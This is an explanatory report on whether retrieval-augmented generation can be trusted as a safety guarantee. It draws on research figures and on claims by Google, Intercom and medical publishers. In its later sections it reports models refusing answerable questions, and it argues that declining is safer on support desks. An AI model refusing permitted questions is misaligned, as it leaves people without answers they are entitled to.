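# Can retrieval-augmented generation be trusted as a safety property in search, customer support and medical question answering?

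## What retrieval-augmented generation is and why it is treated as a safeguard

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A search system first looks for relevant text in a document collection or on the web. The software then gives the model this text along with the question, and the model writes an answer. Google uses RAG for the summaries above its search results, companies use it for assistants that answer customers' questions from help pages, and medical publishers use it to answer clinicians' questions from reference works.

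Many of these organisations present RAG as a safeguard against invented answers. For RAG to work as one, the model has to receive the right document and base its answer on it, but their public statements usually skip the second step.

### Stored knowledge

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters or weights, and the network learns facts in the process. A model can correctly complete "The capital of France is" without consulting a document because that sentence and many like it shaped its weights. Researchers call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge" or "parametric memory". *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of language models in risk analysis, contrasts it with non-parametric knowledge, which is held in outside sources such as a database.

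No one can read through the knowledge stored in a model's weights and correct it entry by entry. The training text contains errors, and it mentions some facts constantly and others once or never. When a user asks about a fact that the weights do not encode, the model still produces the most probable wording, which can be a fluent falsehood, called a hallucination. Stored knowledge also ends at the date the developers collected the training text. If a clothing shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 in March, a model whose training text ends in February can have at most the old rule in its weights. More likely it has nothing about the shop, and it may well answer "30 days" because many shops have that rule.

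### One question through the pipeline

A customer now asks the shop's support assistant, "Can I still return a jacket I bought three weeks ago?" The answer is yes under the old rule and no under the new one.

Long before anyone asks a question, the shop's software splits every help page into passages, because a search over short pieces of text finds a specific rule more easily than a search over whole manuals. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia's articles into 21 million pieces of 100 words each in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Where the text is split can matter. If one passage ends with "Refunds within 14 days" and the next begins with "30 days for members", the search may return the rule without its exception.

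A second model then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists go into a database. When the customer's question arrives, the software embeds it too and looks for the passages whose lists match it best. Lewis and colleagues scored each match with the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The software passes on the best-scoring passages, five or ten of them in the training of that first system. A passage about refunds can score well even if the customer wrote "return", because the comparison depends on meaning rather than exact wording. But if someone forgot to delete the old help page, its passage about 30 days will score about as well as the new one, because both cover the same subject and the score does not reflect which rule is in force.

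Some services add steps before they search. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, which describes the company's support assistant Fin, lists a step that rewords unclear questions and another that checks whether the client has prepared a fixed answer for the topic.

Next the software assembles the prompt, the complete text that the model receives. A typical prompt contains an instruction such as "answer only from the passages below", then the passages, then the customer's question. The model processes all of this as one sequence and generates the answer word by word. The probability of each word depends on the whole prompt and on the weights, where the model's knowledge is stored. The retrieved passage makes "14" more likely, while the weights may make "30" more likely. A clearly worded passage will usually have the stronger effect, but it cannot rule out "30".

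Finally, the assistant shows a link to the help page. In some systems, the model writes the reference in its answer. In others, a separate program compares the finished answer with the passages and attaches the closest match. The customer can then see that a related page exists, but not whether the answer came from it.

### Fixed collections and the open web

Unlike the shop in this example, a search engine doesn't control what its collection contains, and it also has to work out what to look for. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* covers a talk by a Google engineer, who said that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, consist of a normal search plus a few extra queries, with the summary built on top of the older ranking system. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners that explains these extra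 queries, which it calls "query fan-out". Google writes that for a question about a lawn full of weeds, the model might also request results on the best herbicides and on removing weeds without chemicals. According to Google's help pages, AI Mode, a more conversational version of the search engine, divides the question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once.

A model with a browsing tool writes a query, gets back a list of titles and snippets, chooses which pages to open, and at some point stops searching and answers. It can fail by never opening the right page, even when that page is in its list of results. The shop's pipeline can't fail this way because its software automatically puts the top passages into the prompt. Browsing is also harder to audit, because the set of documents changes from one question to the next and nobody approved it beforehand.

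### Where the technique came from

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, had a more modest aim than later marketing would suggest. They listed the drawbacks of models that rely on stored knowledge alone: such models cannot easily extend or revise what they hold, they give little insight into their predictions, and they hallucinate. Pairing a model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia was meant to ease these problems. In one of the two versions that they built, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

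p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z. The first factor is the weight that the search component gives to a passage, and it grows with the match between the embeddings. The second is the probability that the language model produces y when its input contains the question and that passage.

Once the right passage has been retrieved, safety depends entirely on the second factor. If the model's output does not depend on the passage at all, the second factor is the same for every z and equals the probability the model would give to y with no documents. The weights in the first factor sum to one, so the formula then returns exactly the answer from stored knowledge, however good the search was. Training pushes the model away from this extreme, but the formula allows it, along with every degree of partial dependence. Most systems today put several passages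 into one prompt and drop the sum, but the second factor remains.

The results were good for their time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the best RAG version matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval scored 36.6%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's language model had only 400 million. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one generated with RAG and one by the same type of model without retrieval. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%.

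Lewis and colleagues also tested whether new documents would change the answers. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% (2018 copy, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 copy, 2018 leaders). This is evidence that the passages steered most of the answers. It is weaker grounds for trusting a current product, partly because the system still missed about three answers in ten with the right copy, and partly because Lewis and colleagues had trained the search component and the language model together on question answering. Many deployed systems connect a general-purpose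 model to a search index without joint training.

When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system still answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions correctly. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out a span of text, which would score zero. They attributed the correct answers to clues in the documents, and noted elsewhere in the paper that the model can use its stored knowledge when Wikipedia does not cover a question. From a safety point of view, a shop or a hospital might prefer no answer when the retrieved passages do not contain one.

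Lewis and colleagues closed their paper by claiming that the model would hallucinate less, but warned that Wikipedia or any other outside source will probably never be entirely factual. They also suggested giving the system a medical index. They did not offer a safety property, which is stronger than an average improvement because it must hold in every case or within a stated failure rate. Researchers still describe the technique in similar terms. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents RAG as a way to help with factual questions beyond the training data that requires more storage and computing.

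### Why deployers came to rely on it

An organisation that deploys a language model usually did not train it and cannot usefully inspect its weights, but it can inspect the documents the model is given. Staff can approve a help page before the assistant gets access to it, and Intercom lists among Fin's sources material that clients have "approved as accurate and safe sources". When the refund period changes, someone edits one page and the software embeds it again, which costs almost nothing compared with retraining a model. If a customer complains, staff can look up which passages were in the prompt. Compliance departments already apply these controls to manuals and scripts, so RAG lets them fit a language model into existing procedures.

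The research group TAIRC argues in *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* that the technique's main safety advantage is that it allows this inspection, but only if the operator records the original question, any rewording of it, the version of the collection, the exact passages retrieved and the model's configuration. A list of sources under the answer is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how the system chose them.

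Citations are appealing because they seem to let readers check an answer themselves. TAIRC describes a 2025 experiment by Yifan Ding and colleagues in which people reported more trust in a model's answers when citations accompanied them, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Participants who opened the citations reported less trust. Citations can therefore raise confidence among readers who do not check them. TAIRC also points out that 2024 guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, treats adding retrieval as a system change that calls for documentation and a new risk assessment, rather than as an assurance.

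Approval and updating apply to the documents, and logging records what happened, but none of them directly controls whether the model generates "14" or "30".

### What deployers say, and the step they leave out

Google defended AI Overviews in May 2024, after the feature had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. Google's post, *AI Overviews*, said the feature was "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results" and therefore generally did not hallucinate as other products might. Google attributed the errors to misread queries, misread nuances of language on web pages, and a shortage of good pages on some topics. It did not list cases in which the model has a good page in its input but answers from stored knowledge instead.

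Google's later statements vary in confidence. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) repeated the claim about AI Overviews but conceded that AI Mode could, in rare cases, confidently present inaccurate information. It also describes how Google rewards the model during training for statements that its inputs support. Such training would have little point if putting pages into the input were enough to ensure such support. Google's 2026 guide for website owners calls RAG a technique to "improve the quality, accuracy, and freshness of AI responses", which is close to what Lewis and colleagues offered. For ordinary users, Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and recommends following the links. In spring 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the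 cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims checked.

Intercom's wording shows the gap most clearly. The company writes that adding the retrieved text to the question ensures that the model "has access to the most relevant and up-to-date information". Retrieval provides that access, but the customer with the jacket needs the model to use the information, so relying on retrieval means assuming that a model given the right document will answer from it. Intercom does not rely only on this assumption, since Fin checks each finished answer against the client's support content and passes the conversation to a person if the answer fails. Intercom still promises on the same page that customers can "always trust Fin's answers".

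Medical publishers jump to the same conclusion in stronger language. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, described its answers in a January 2026 press release as "synthesized exclusively" from peer-reviewed literature. Elsevier's *How does ClinicalKey AI manage hallucinations?* (2026) compares the product to an open-book exam and an ordinary language model to a closed-book one. But a model given retrieved documents can still answer from what it learned in training, just as a student in an open-book exam can still answer from memory.

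Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians consult during patient care. Its product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, states that the AI tool "draws only from UpToDate content". But *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, a paper by Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues that the company published in May 2026, reports that the model can bring in outside information, which it calls model knowledge, even though its instructions permit only UpToDate content. The researchers ran 1,066 medical queries, broke the answers into 15,681 claims and flagged 608 of them, or 3.9%, as possible model knowledge. That is more than one flagged claim for every two queries. The test wrongly flags between 1% and 4% of claims even under bench conditions, so it cannot show whether the true rate is close to zero or close to 3%. Some of the claims that did draw on model knowledge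 were correct, such as one that expanded an unusual abbreviation.

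## Stating the safety claim so that it can be tested

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, has to specify a particular harmful answer and the maximum rate at which it may occur.

### From "never" to a failure rate

The idea of a safety property comes from the study of computer programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided what a programmer must prove into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In Lamport's example, one program puts messages into a buffer, a storage area with limited room, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the programs never put a message into a full buffer or take one from an empty buffer.

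Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if every run outside it goes wrong at some definite point i, beyond repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of the run. In the clothing shop, the bad event is that the assistant tells a customer a refund period other than the one in force. An auditor could point to the line in the log where this happened, and a correct answer to the next customer would not undo it. An assistant that passes every question to a person would satisfy this property, so the shop also needs a requirement that customers get answers.

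The usual claim for RAG is that it makes answers more accurate on average, which is a claim about all the runs taken together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service contract that caps the mean response time over all runs. Whether one slow response is acceptable then depends on how fast the others were. Similarly, the shop's assistant can be more accurate on average with RAG and still give the customer with the jacket the wrong rule.

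A language model picks each word from a probability distribution, so no one can promise that it will never fail. Safety engineers have the same difficulty with valves and sensors, and they state a maximum failure rate instead. IEC (2022), which publishes the IEC 61508 standard for electronic safety systems, describes high safety integrity as a low probability that a protective function fails when it has to operate. The standard has four levels of safety integrity. A function at the lowest level reduces risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and a function at the highest level reduces it by a factor of up to 100,000. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, reducing the risk by a factor of 80 means it happens about once in 800 years. IEC includes decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety among its examples of systems that the standard can cover.

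Engineers call the relevant number the probability of failure on demand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says it suits equipment that acts only when something else has become unsafe, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. A retrieved passage serves a similar purpose when the model's stored knowledge is wrong. Each question where that happens is a demand on the safeguard, which fails if the system still gives the wrong answer.

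### True, supported and dependent

An accuracy score records whether answers are true. It doesn't record whether the linked source supports them or whether the model would have answered differently had the source been different. Suppose the shop's current rule is 14 days:

| How the answer arises | True | Linked page supports it | Depends on a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days", taken from the current page | yes | yes | yes |
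| "14 days", from stored knowledge, with a link to the current page | yes | yes | no |
| "30 days", taken from an old page that the assistant links to | no | yes | yes |
| "30 days", from stored knowledge, with a link to the current page | no | no | no |

Both "14 days" answers get full marks for accuracy and for citation. If the shop shortens the period to 10 days, the two answers will differ, because the one from stored knowledge will still be "14". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore credits a correct answer to retrieval only if the model could not answer correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

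*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement and faithful if the model relied on that source. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. As *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) points out, this figure comes from one open model and documents that the experimenters had altered to mislead it, so it is not an estimate for commercial products.

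Dependence is also harder to observe than truth or support. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a security rule under which secret inputs must not affect what ordinary users see. Nobody can check this rule from a single run, because it concerns what would have happened with other inputs. Likewise, a log entry with the right passage and the right answer fits both "14 days" rows of the table. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the passage and ask again. A later section describes methods for doing this.

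Dependence alone is not enough for safety either, as the answer from the old page shows. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that misleading evidence can make a model replace an answer it previously got right, and that ordinary accuracy scores do not separate these replacements from errors the model would have made anyway.

### The chain from document to reader

Several things must go well for the customer with the jacket to learn the right rule. The shop must have a correct page about refunds, the search must put the right passage from that page into the prompt, and the model must base its answer on the passage. If the passage is missing, because nobody wrote it or the search did not find it, the model must abstain, which means declining to answer or handing the question to a person. The answer must also not mislead the reader, for example by giving the 14-day rule correctly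 but leaving out an exception for members.

The shop's staff control the page and its engineers control the search, but whether the answer uses the passage and whether the system abstains depend mostly on the model. Abstention is the fallback, so it matters only when an earlier step has failed.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence on abstention. One model was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages per question. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of questions correctly when it had no passages and a different instruction. But this was only one model, and off-topic passages are easier to recognise as useless than last year's refund page. Wolters Kluwer's tests also flagged possible use of outside knowledge despite a similar instruction. Strict abstention can withhold correct answers. When the search missed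 the right text, the model in *In RAG We Trust?* failed on eight questions it could otherwise answer, including which team Colin Kaepernick played for.

Readers often can't easily tell from a wrong answer which step failed. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked an OpenAI model with web search whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim. A reader would see only a confident answer with a citation to PayPal's own site.

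### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real product. Let r be the probability that the right passage reaches the prompt, and m the probability of a wrong answer when it doesn't. Let c be the share of questions on which stored knowledge disagrees with the passage, and f the probability that the model follows the passage in such a conflict. If the passage is always correct, and the model is always right when there is no conflict, then

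P(failure) = (1 − r) · m + r · c · (1 − f)

Suppose the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, the model errs 30% of the time without it, stored knowledge disagrees with the passage on 5% of questions, and the model follows the passage in 80% of those:

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.015 + 0.0095 = 0.0245

That is 2.45%, or 245 wrong answers in 10,000. The passage is missing for 500 questions, and 150 of the answers to them are wrong. It is present for 9,500, of which 475 are conflicts, and 95 of those go wrong. (The 30% can be much higher than the 5% because a model often has no settled answer at all. It then takes the passage's answer without any conflict, but has to guess if the passage is missing.)

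The shop would see an accuracy of about 97.5%. If the model would get 30% of all questions wrong without passages, retrieval cuts its errors to about a twelfth. But the model still fails in one in five of the conflict cases, which are the cases the shop supplied the document for. A protective device that fails on one demand in five reduces risk by a factor of five, which is too little for even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

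If better search raises r to 99%, total failures fall from 245 to 129, but failures in conflict cases rise slightly, from 95 to 99, because more of the conflicts now reach the model with the right passage. If the shop then changes several rules at once and the share of conflicts, c, jumps from 5% to 50%, the failure rate rises to 11%, even though the search and the model are as good as before.

Walters and colleagues tested models on facts that had changed after the models were trained, including 50 outdated sports claims. With the right Wikipedia page in the prompt, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed none of the 50 claims, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed one, and the smaller qwen3-8b endorsed 8 of 49. A failure rate of 20% in conflicts is therefore too pessimistic for the larger models when the software gives them the page. When the models had to find and open the page themselves, they endorsed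 14 of 50, 11 of 47 and 16 of 49 respectively, all above 20%.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that search failures are independent of errors in stored knowledge. A recent rule change can cause both, since the new page may not be in the index yet and the old rule is still in the weights. In the extreme case, the 500 questions that the search misses are the same 500 on which stored knowledge is out of date. Unless the model abstains, it gets all of them wrong, and the failure rate doubles to 5% even though the averages for search and conflict are unchanged.

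Littlewood and Strigini write that when separate teams write programs for the same task, an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another, because some inputs are harder. Language models show the same pattern. Walters and colleagues took the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had failed with its own web search and gave them to seven model configurations, with a fixed set of search results. For seven of nine types of failure, those prompts were significantly more likely to fail again. A deployer who adds a second model as a checker therefore can't multiply the two error rates to get the rate at which both fail.

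### How many tests are enough

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 questions. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had reported series of keyhole operations without a single major vascular injury. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

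For the shop, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 1% (3/300). But if conflicts make up 5% of questions, only about 15 of the 300 tests were conflicts, and the upper limit for those is 20% (3/15). (The exact formula gives 18%, since the shortcut is meant for samples above 30.) An assistant that fails in one conflict out of ten would pass all 15 tests about 21% of the time. Drug safety reviewers already calculate separate limits in this way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group or sex.

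To bound the failure rate in conflict cases at 1%, the shop needs to test about 300 of them without a failure. Random sampling would take some 6,000 questions to produce that many, so testers have to seek out conflict cases. They could then try to refute this claim: "When the current refund passage is in the prompt and the model would otherwise give a different answer, the assistant states the wrong rule at most 1% of the time." A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Stricter claims require many more tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 in which the lowest safety level requires 300 demands without failure at 95% confidence, the next 3,000 and the highest 300,000.

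Testers could also bound each link separately and combine the results, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this makes the total more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. The overall claim is better tested on the complete system, though separate tests help locate a fault.

The rule of three also requires independent tests. Three hundred rewordings of one question about jackets are closer to one test than to 300. Repeating a question shows how consistently the assistant answers it, which matters for customer support, but not how well it answers other questions. The conflict cases should resemble the ones customers bring, with the same mix of recent changes, exceptions and badly worded questions.

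Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because, they argue, a program's probability of success is rarely constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. A change to the refund rule could make a well-tested assistant fail in the same way. They prefer mathematical proof that software meets its specification, but nobody has a specification that covers every question a customer might ask in ordinary language. Littlewood and Strigini accept statistical testing for modest reliability goals but reject it for extreme ones, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A 1% limit on wrong refund answers is modest by that standard.

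Even then, the result holds only for the version tested. Daniels and Tudor write that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show why the earlier results still apply. The shop could probably do so after correcting a page about shoe sizes, but not after its supplier replaces the language model.

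## Checking that the right passage reaches the model

In the worked example above, search failures cause more wrong answers than knowledge conflicts do. A search can fail because nobody wrote the needed page, or because it returns something else even though the page is in the collection.

### How a search misses a page that exists

Suppose the shop's help page reads: "You can return unworn clothing for a refund within 14 days of delivery. Keep the labels on and include the receipt. We exchange sale items but do not refund them. Members have 30 days." The software cuts pages after a fixed number of words, and here the cut falls after the second sentence.

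A customer asks about returning a jacket bought three weeks ago. The first passage matches the question closely, so it goes into the prompt. The second is mostly about sale items, and its last sentence doesn't mention returns, so it ranks ninth. The software passes only the top five passages to the model, and the assistant tells the customer that the refund period has ended. This is wrong if the customer is a member, even though the model followed the passage it was given and the linked page contains the 14-day rule.

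Laws have the same structure of rules and exceptions. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) found that fixed-size splitting of Germany's civil code routinely separates conditions from consequences. Splitting along the code's sections and subsections gave the best retrieval. *StrucChunk* (2026) used a similar method on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and covered every section with 40.3% fewer passages than a common splitting method needed.

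Splitting by structure has limits, though. *NitiBench* (2025) found that about 20% of sections in Thai law were too long for a single passage under any of the simple splitting methods it tried. An exception may also be in another provision, linked to the rule only by a cross-reference, and none of the methods in the German study followed cross-references. Larger passages keep more exceptions with their rules, but according to *RAGSmith* (2025) they dilute relevance, because a passage on many topics matches a question on one of them less well. Another option is to add surrounding context to each passage's embedding, which generally improved search across a collection in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026). For example, "Members have 30 days" is much easier to find with the heading "Refunds for clothing" attached.

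The search can also pick the wrong document when several have similar wording. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) calls this document-level retrieval mismatch and attributes it partly to splitting documents into passages, since a clause separated from its contract looks much like the same clause in another. A shop with separate terms for clothing, gift cards and foreign branches has the same problem.

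Old and new editions of the same document are even harder to tell apart, as with the shop's old refund page. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested this in *VersionRAG*, using software manuals that exist in many editions. They asked, for instance, how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool. An ordinary RAG system retrieved conflicting passages from versions 14, 15 and 16. It answered only 11 of 20 such questions correctly.

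In other cases the question doesn't contain enough information to search with. "Can I send this back?" does not specify the item, the purchase date or whether the customer is a member. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models abstained when a passage was visibly incomplete, but they often invented an answer when an ambiguous question could be answered from general knowledge. Some questions need two searches. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of a user asking for the specifications of the server used in Project X. The project's documents contain only a server ID, and the specifications are in another database.

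None of these failures produces an error message. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, a store of saved pages, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page. A search over embeddings always returns its best-scoring passages, however poor they are.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are needed to answer the question, and recall is the share of needed passages that the search retrieves. Answering the jacket question requires two passages, the 14-day rule and the exception for members. If the search returns five passages that include the rule but not the exception, precision is 1/5, or 20%, and recall is 1/2, or 50%.

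Coverage here means the share of questions for which every needed passage reaches the model. If ten questions need two passages each and the search finds 18 of the 20, recall is 90%. Coverage is also 90% if both missing passages belong to one question, but 80% if they belong to different ones. If every question needs a rule and its exception, and the search finds only the rules, recall is 50% and coverage is zero. A safety case needs coverage, which corresponds to r in the previous section's formula.

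Published recall figures often use a looser test. Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs*, counted a search as successful if any of the top five passages contained the wording of the answer. By that measure, searches of Wikipedia succeeded for 65% to 76% of questions in four standard test sets. The shop's search would pass the same test with a passage about 14-day delivery.

### When the passages are not enough

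Measuring recall and coverage requires a list of the right passages, which nobody has for a question that a customer has just typed. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google research paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposes a test that works without one. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Contradictory or inconclusive information makes a context insufficient.

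The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. Last year's refund page alone is sufficient context for the answer "30 days". If the model receives both last year's and this year's pages without dates, the context is insufficient because the pages contradict each other. The 14-day passage without its exception would probably count as sufficient, since nothing in it indicates that an exception exists. So a sufficiency check catches some of the failures above and misses others.

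The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand to test whether a model could apply the definition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93.0% of the labels. Searching the context for the correct answer's wording matched only 80.9%, which is a reason to distrust recall figures based on word matching.

The researchers then compared five models on the hand-labelled questions:

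| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the 115 contexts were insufficient, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 40.4% amounts to 21 answers. But Joren and colleagues found the same tendency on 1,452 questions from three public test sets, with Gemini labelling the contexts. Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Chen and colleagues quote a larger effect from the study, a rise in wrong answers from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient context. The 66.1% is far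 above every rate in the table, so it can't be taken as typical.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly in the public test sets. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model's stored knowledge supplied the rest. Joren and colleagues instead used a simple statistical model to calculate a risk score from two signals, a smaller model's classification of the context as sufficient or insufficient and the answering model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. The system abstained if the score was too high.

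With this method, the share of correct answers among those given was 2 to 10% higher than with the confidence estimate alone, depending on the model, the test set and how often the system answered. It did not help Gemma on Musique, a set of questions that require several facts. Training a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples that ended in "I don't know" increased its wrong answers on Musique from 59.4% to about 75%, and it abstained less than before.

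A gain of this size is useful to a shop, but it does not show how often the system fails. An operator can set a stricter threshold and hand more questions over to staff, but then has to measure how many wrong answers still reach customers.

### Have newer models changed this?

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items. The search could use only wiki pages from March 2025 or earlier, but 300 of the questions were about later additions. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The search returned pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which are relevant but don't contain the answer.

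On these 300 questions, models said they lacked the answer an average of 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Retrieval increased abstention here but reduced it in the Google study. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the setting. In another 13.8% of responses with retrieval, the model said the item did not exist. A customer who asks about a brand-new membership scheme could likewise be told that it doesn't exist.

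Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date or size and how often it abstained correctly, although larger models did answer more of the answerable questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini abstained correctly on 70.3% of the unanswerable questions and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 71.3%. Both are among their makers' cheaper models. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better.

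Telling smaller models to abstain does not reliably stop them from answering when the evidence is insufficient. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

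Some recent models are far too quick to decline questions. In *MuninAI* (2026), Qwen3.8 declined 49.8% of questions when the software supplied five research abstracts, compared with 4.0% when it supplied none. If the right abstract was missing, the model treated the information as unavailable and did not try its stored knowledge. This makes a research assistant less useful, but on a support desk declining is safer than giving a wrong answer, provided that a person takes over.

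### The case for robustness

Researchers choose the questions in these tests to expose failures, so ordinary retrieval does less damage than the tests might suggest. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 1,500 general questions, along with whatever passages two standard search methods found in Wikipedia. They varied the number of passages from 5 to 100 and put them in three orders. They measured how often answers with retrieval were at least as good as answers without it, how often adding passages did no harm, and how much the order mattered.

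All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy kept rising as the number of passages grew. This is good evidence that a few irrelevant passages rarely ruin an answer, and that a deployer can accept lower precision for higher recall.

It is weaker evidence about safety, because the first measure compares a system with itself. A question counts as a success even if the model is equally wrong with and without documents. The averages also hide losses on individual questions. Mistral Large did worse with retrieval than without it on about 14% of the questions. Cao and colleagues caution that the remaining 10% may be a problem in high-stakes fields.

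### What rewriting, reranking and filtering can repair

Query rewriting changes the question before the search. For example, it can turn "Can I still return a jacket I bought three weeks ago?" into "refund period for clothing", which is closer to the wording of a help page. It cannot supply the fact that the customer is a member, so the assistant has to ask or look up the account.

In reranking, the first search fetches a longer list, perhaps 50 passages, and a second model scores each one against the question and reorders the list. This could lift the members' exception from ninth place into the top five. Reranking cannot recover a passage that the first search left off the list, and it cannot reliably rank the current rule above an outdated one unless the passages carry dates.

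In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a model answered 25,870 questions without documents and then revised each answer using five retrieved passages. With a keyword search, revision corrected 10.58% of the answers and turned 3.33% from right to wrong. Reranking raised the corrections to 13.42%, but revision still turned 3.06% from right to wrong. The remaining errors included cases where the retrieved passage was fluent and on topic but concerned the wrong person or period.

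Better-matching passages can even make models less likely to abstain. When Thakur and colleagues added both query rewriting and reranking to their search, all 12 models they tested correctly abstained less often. Letting models search up to two more times reduced correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Repeated search gives the model more chances to find something that only resembles an answer, even though it is the obvious remedy for the Project X question.

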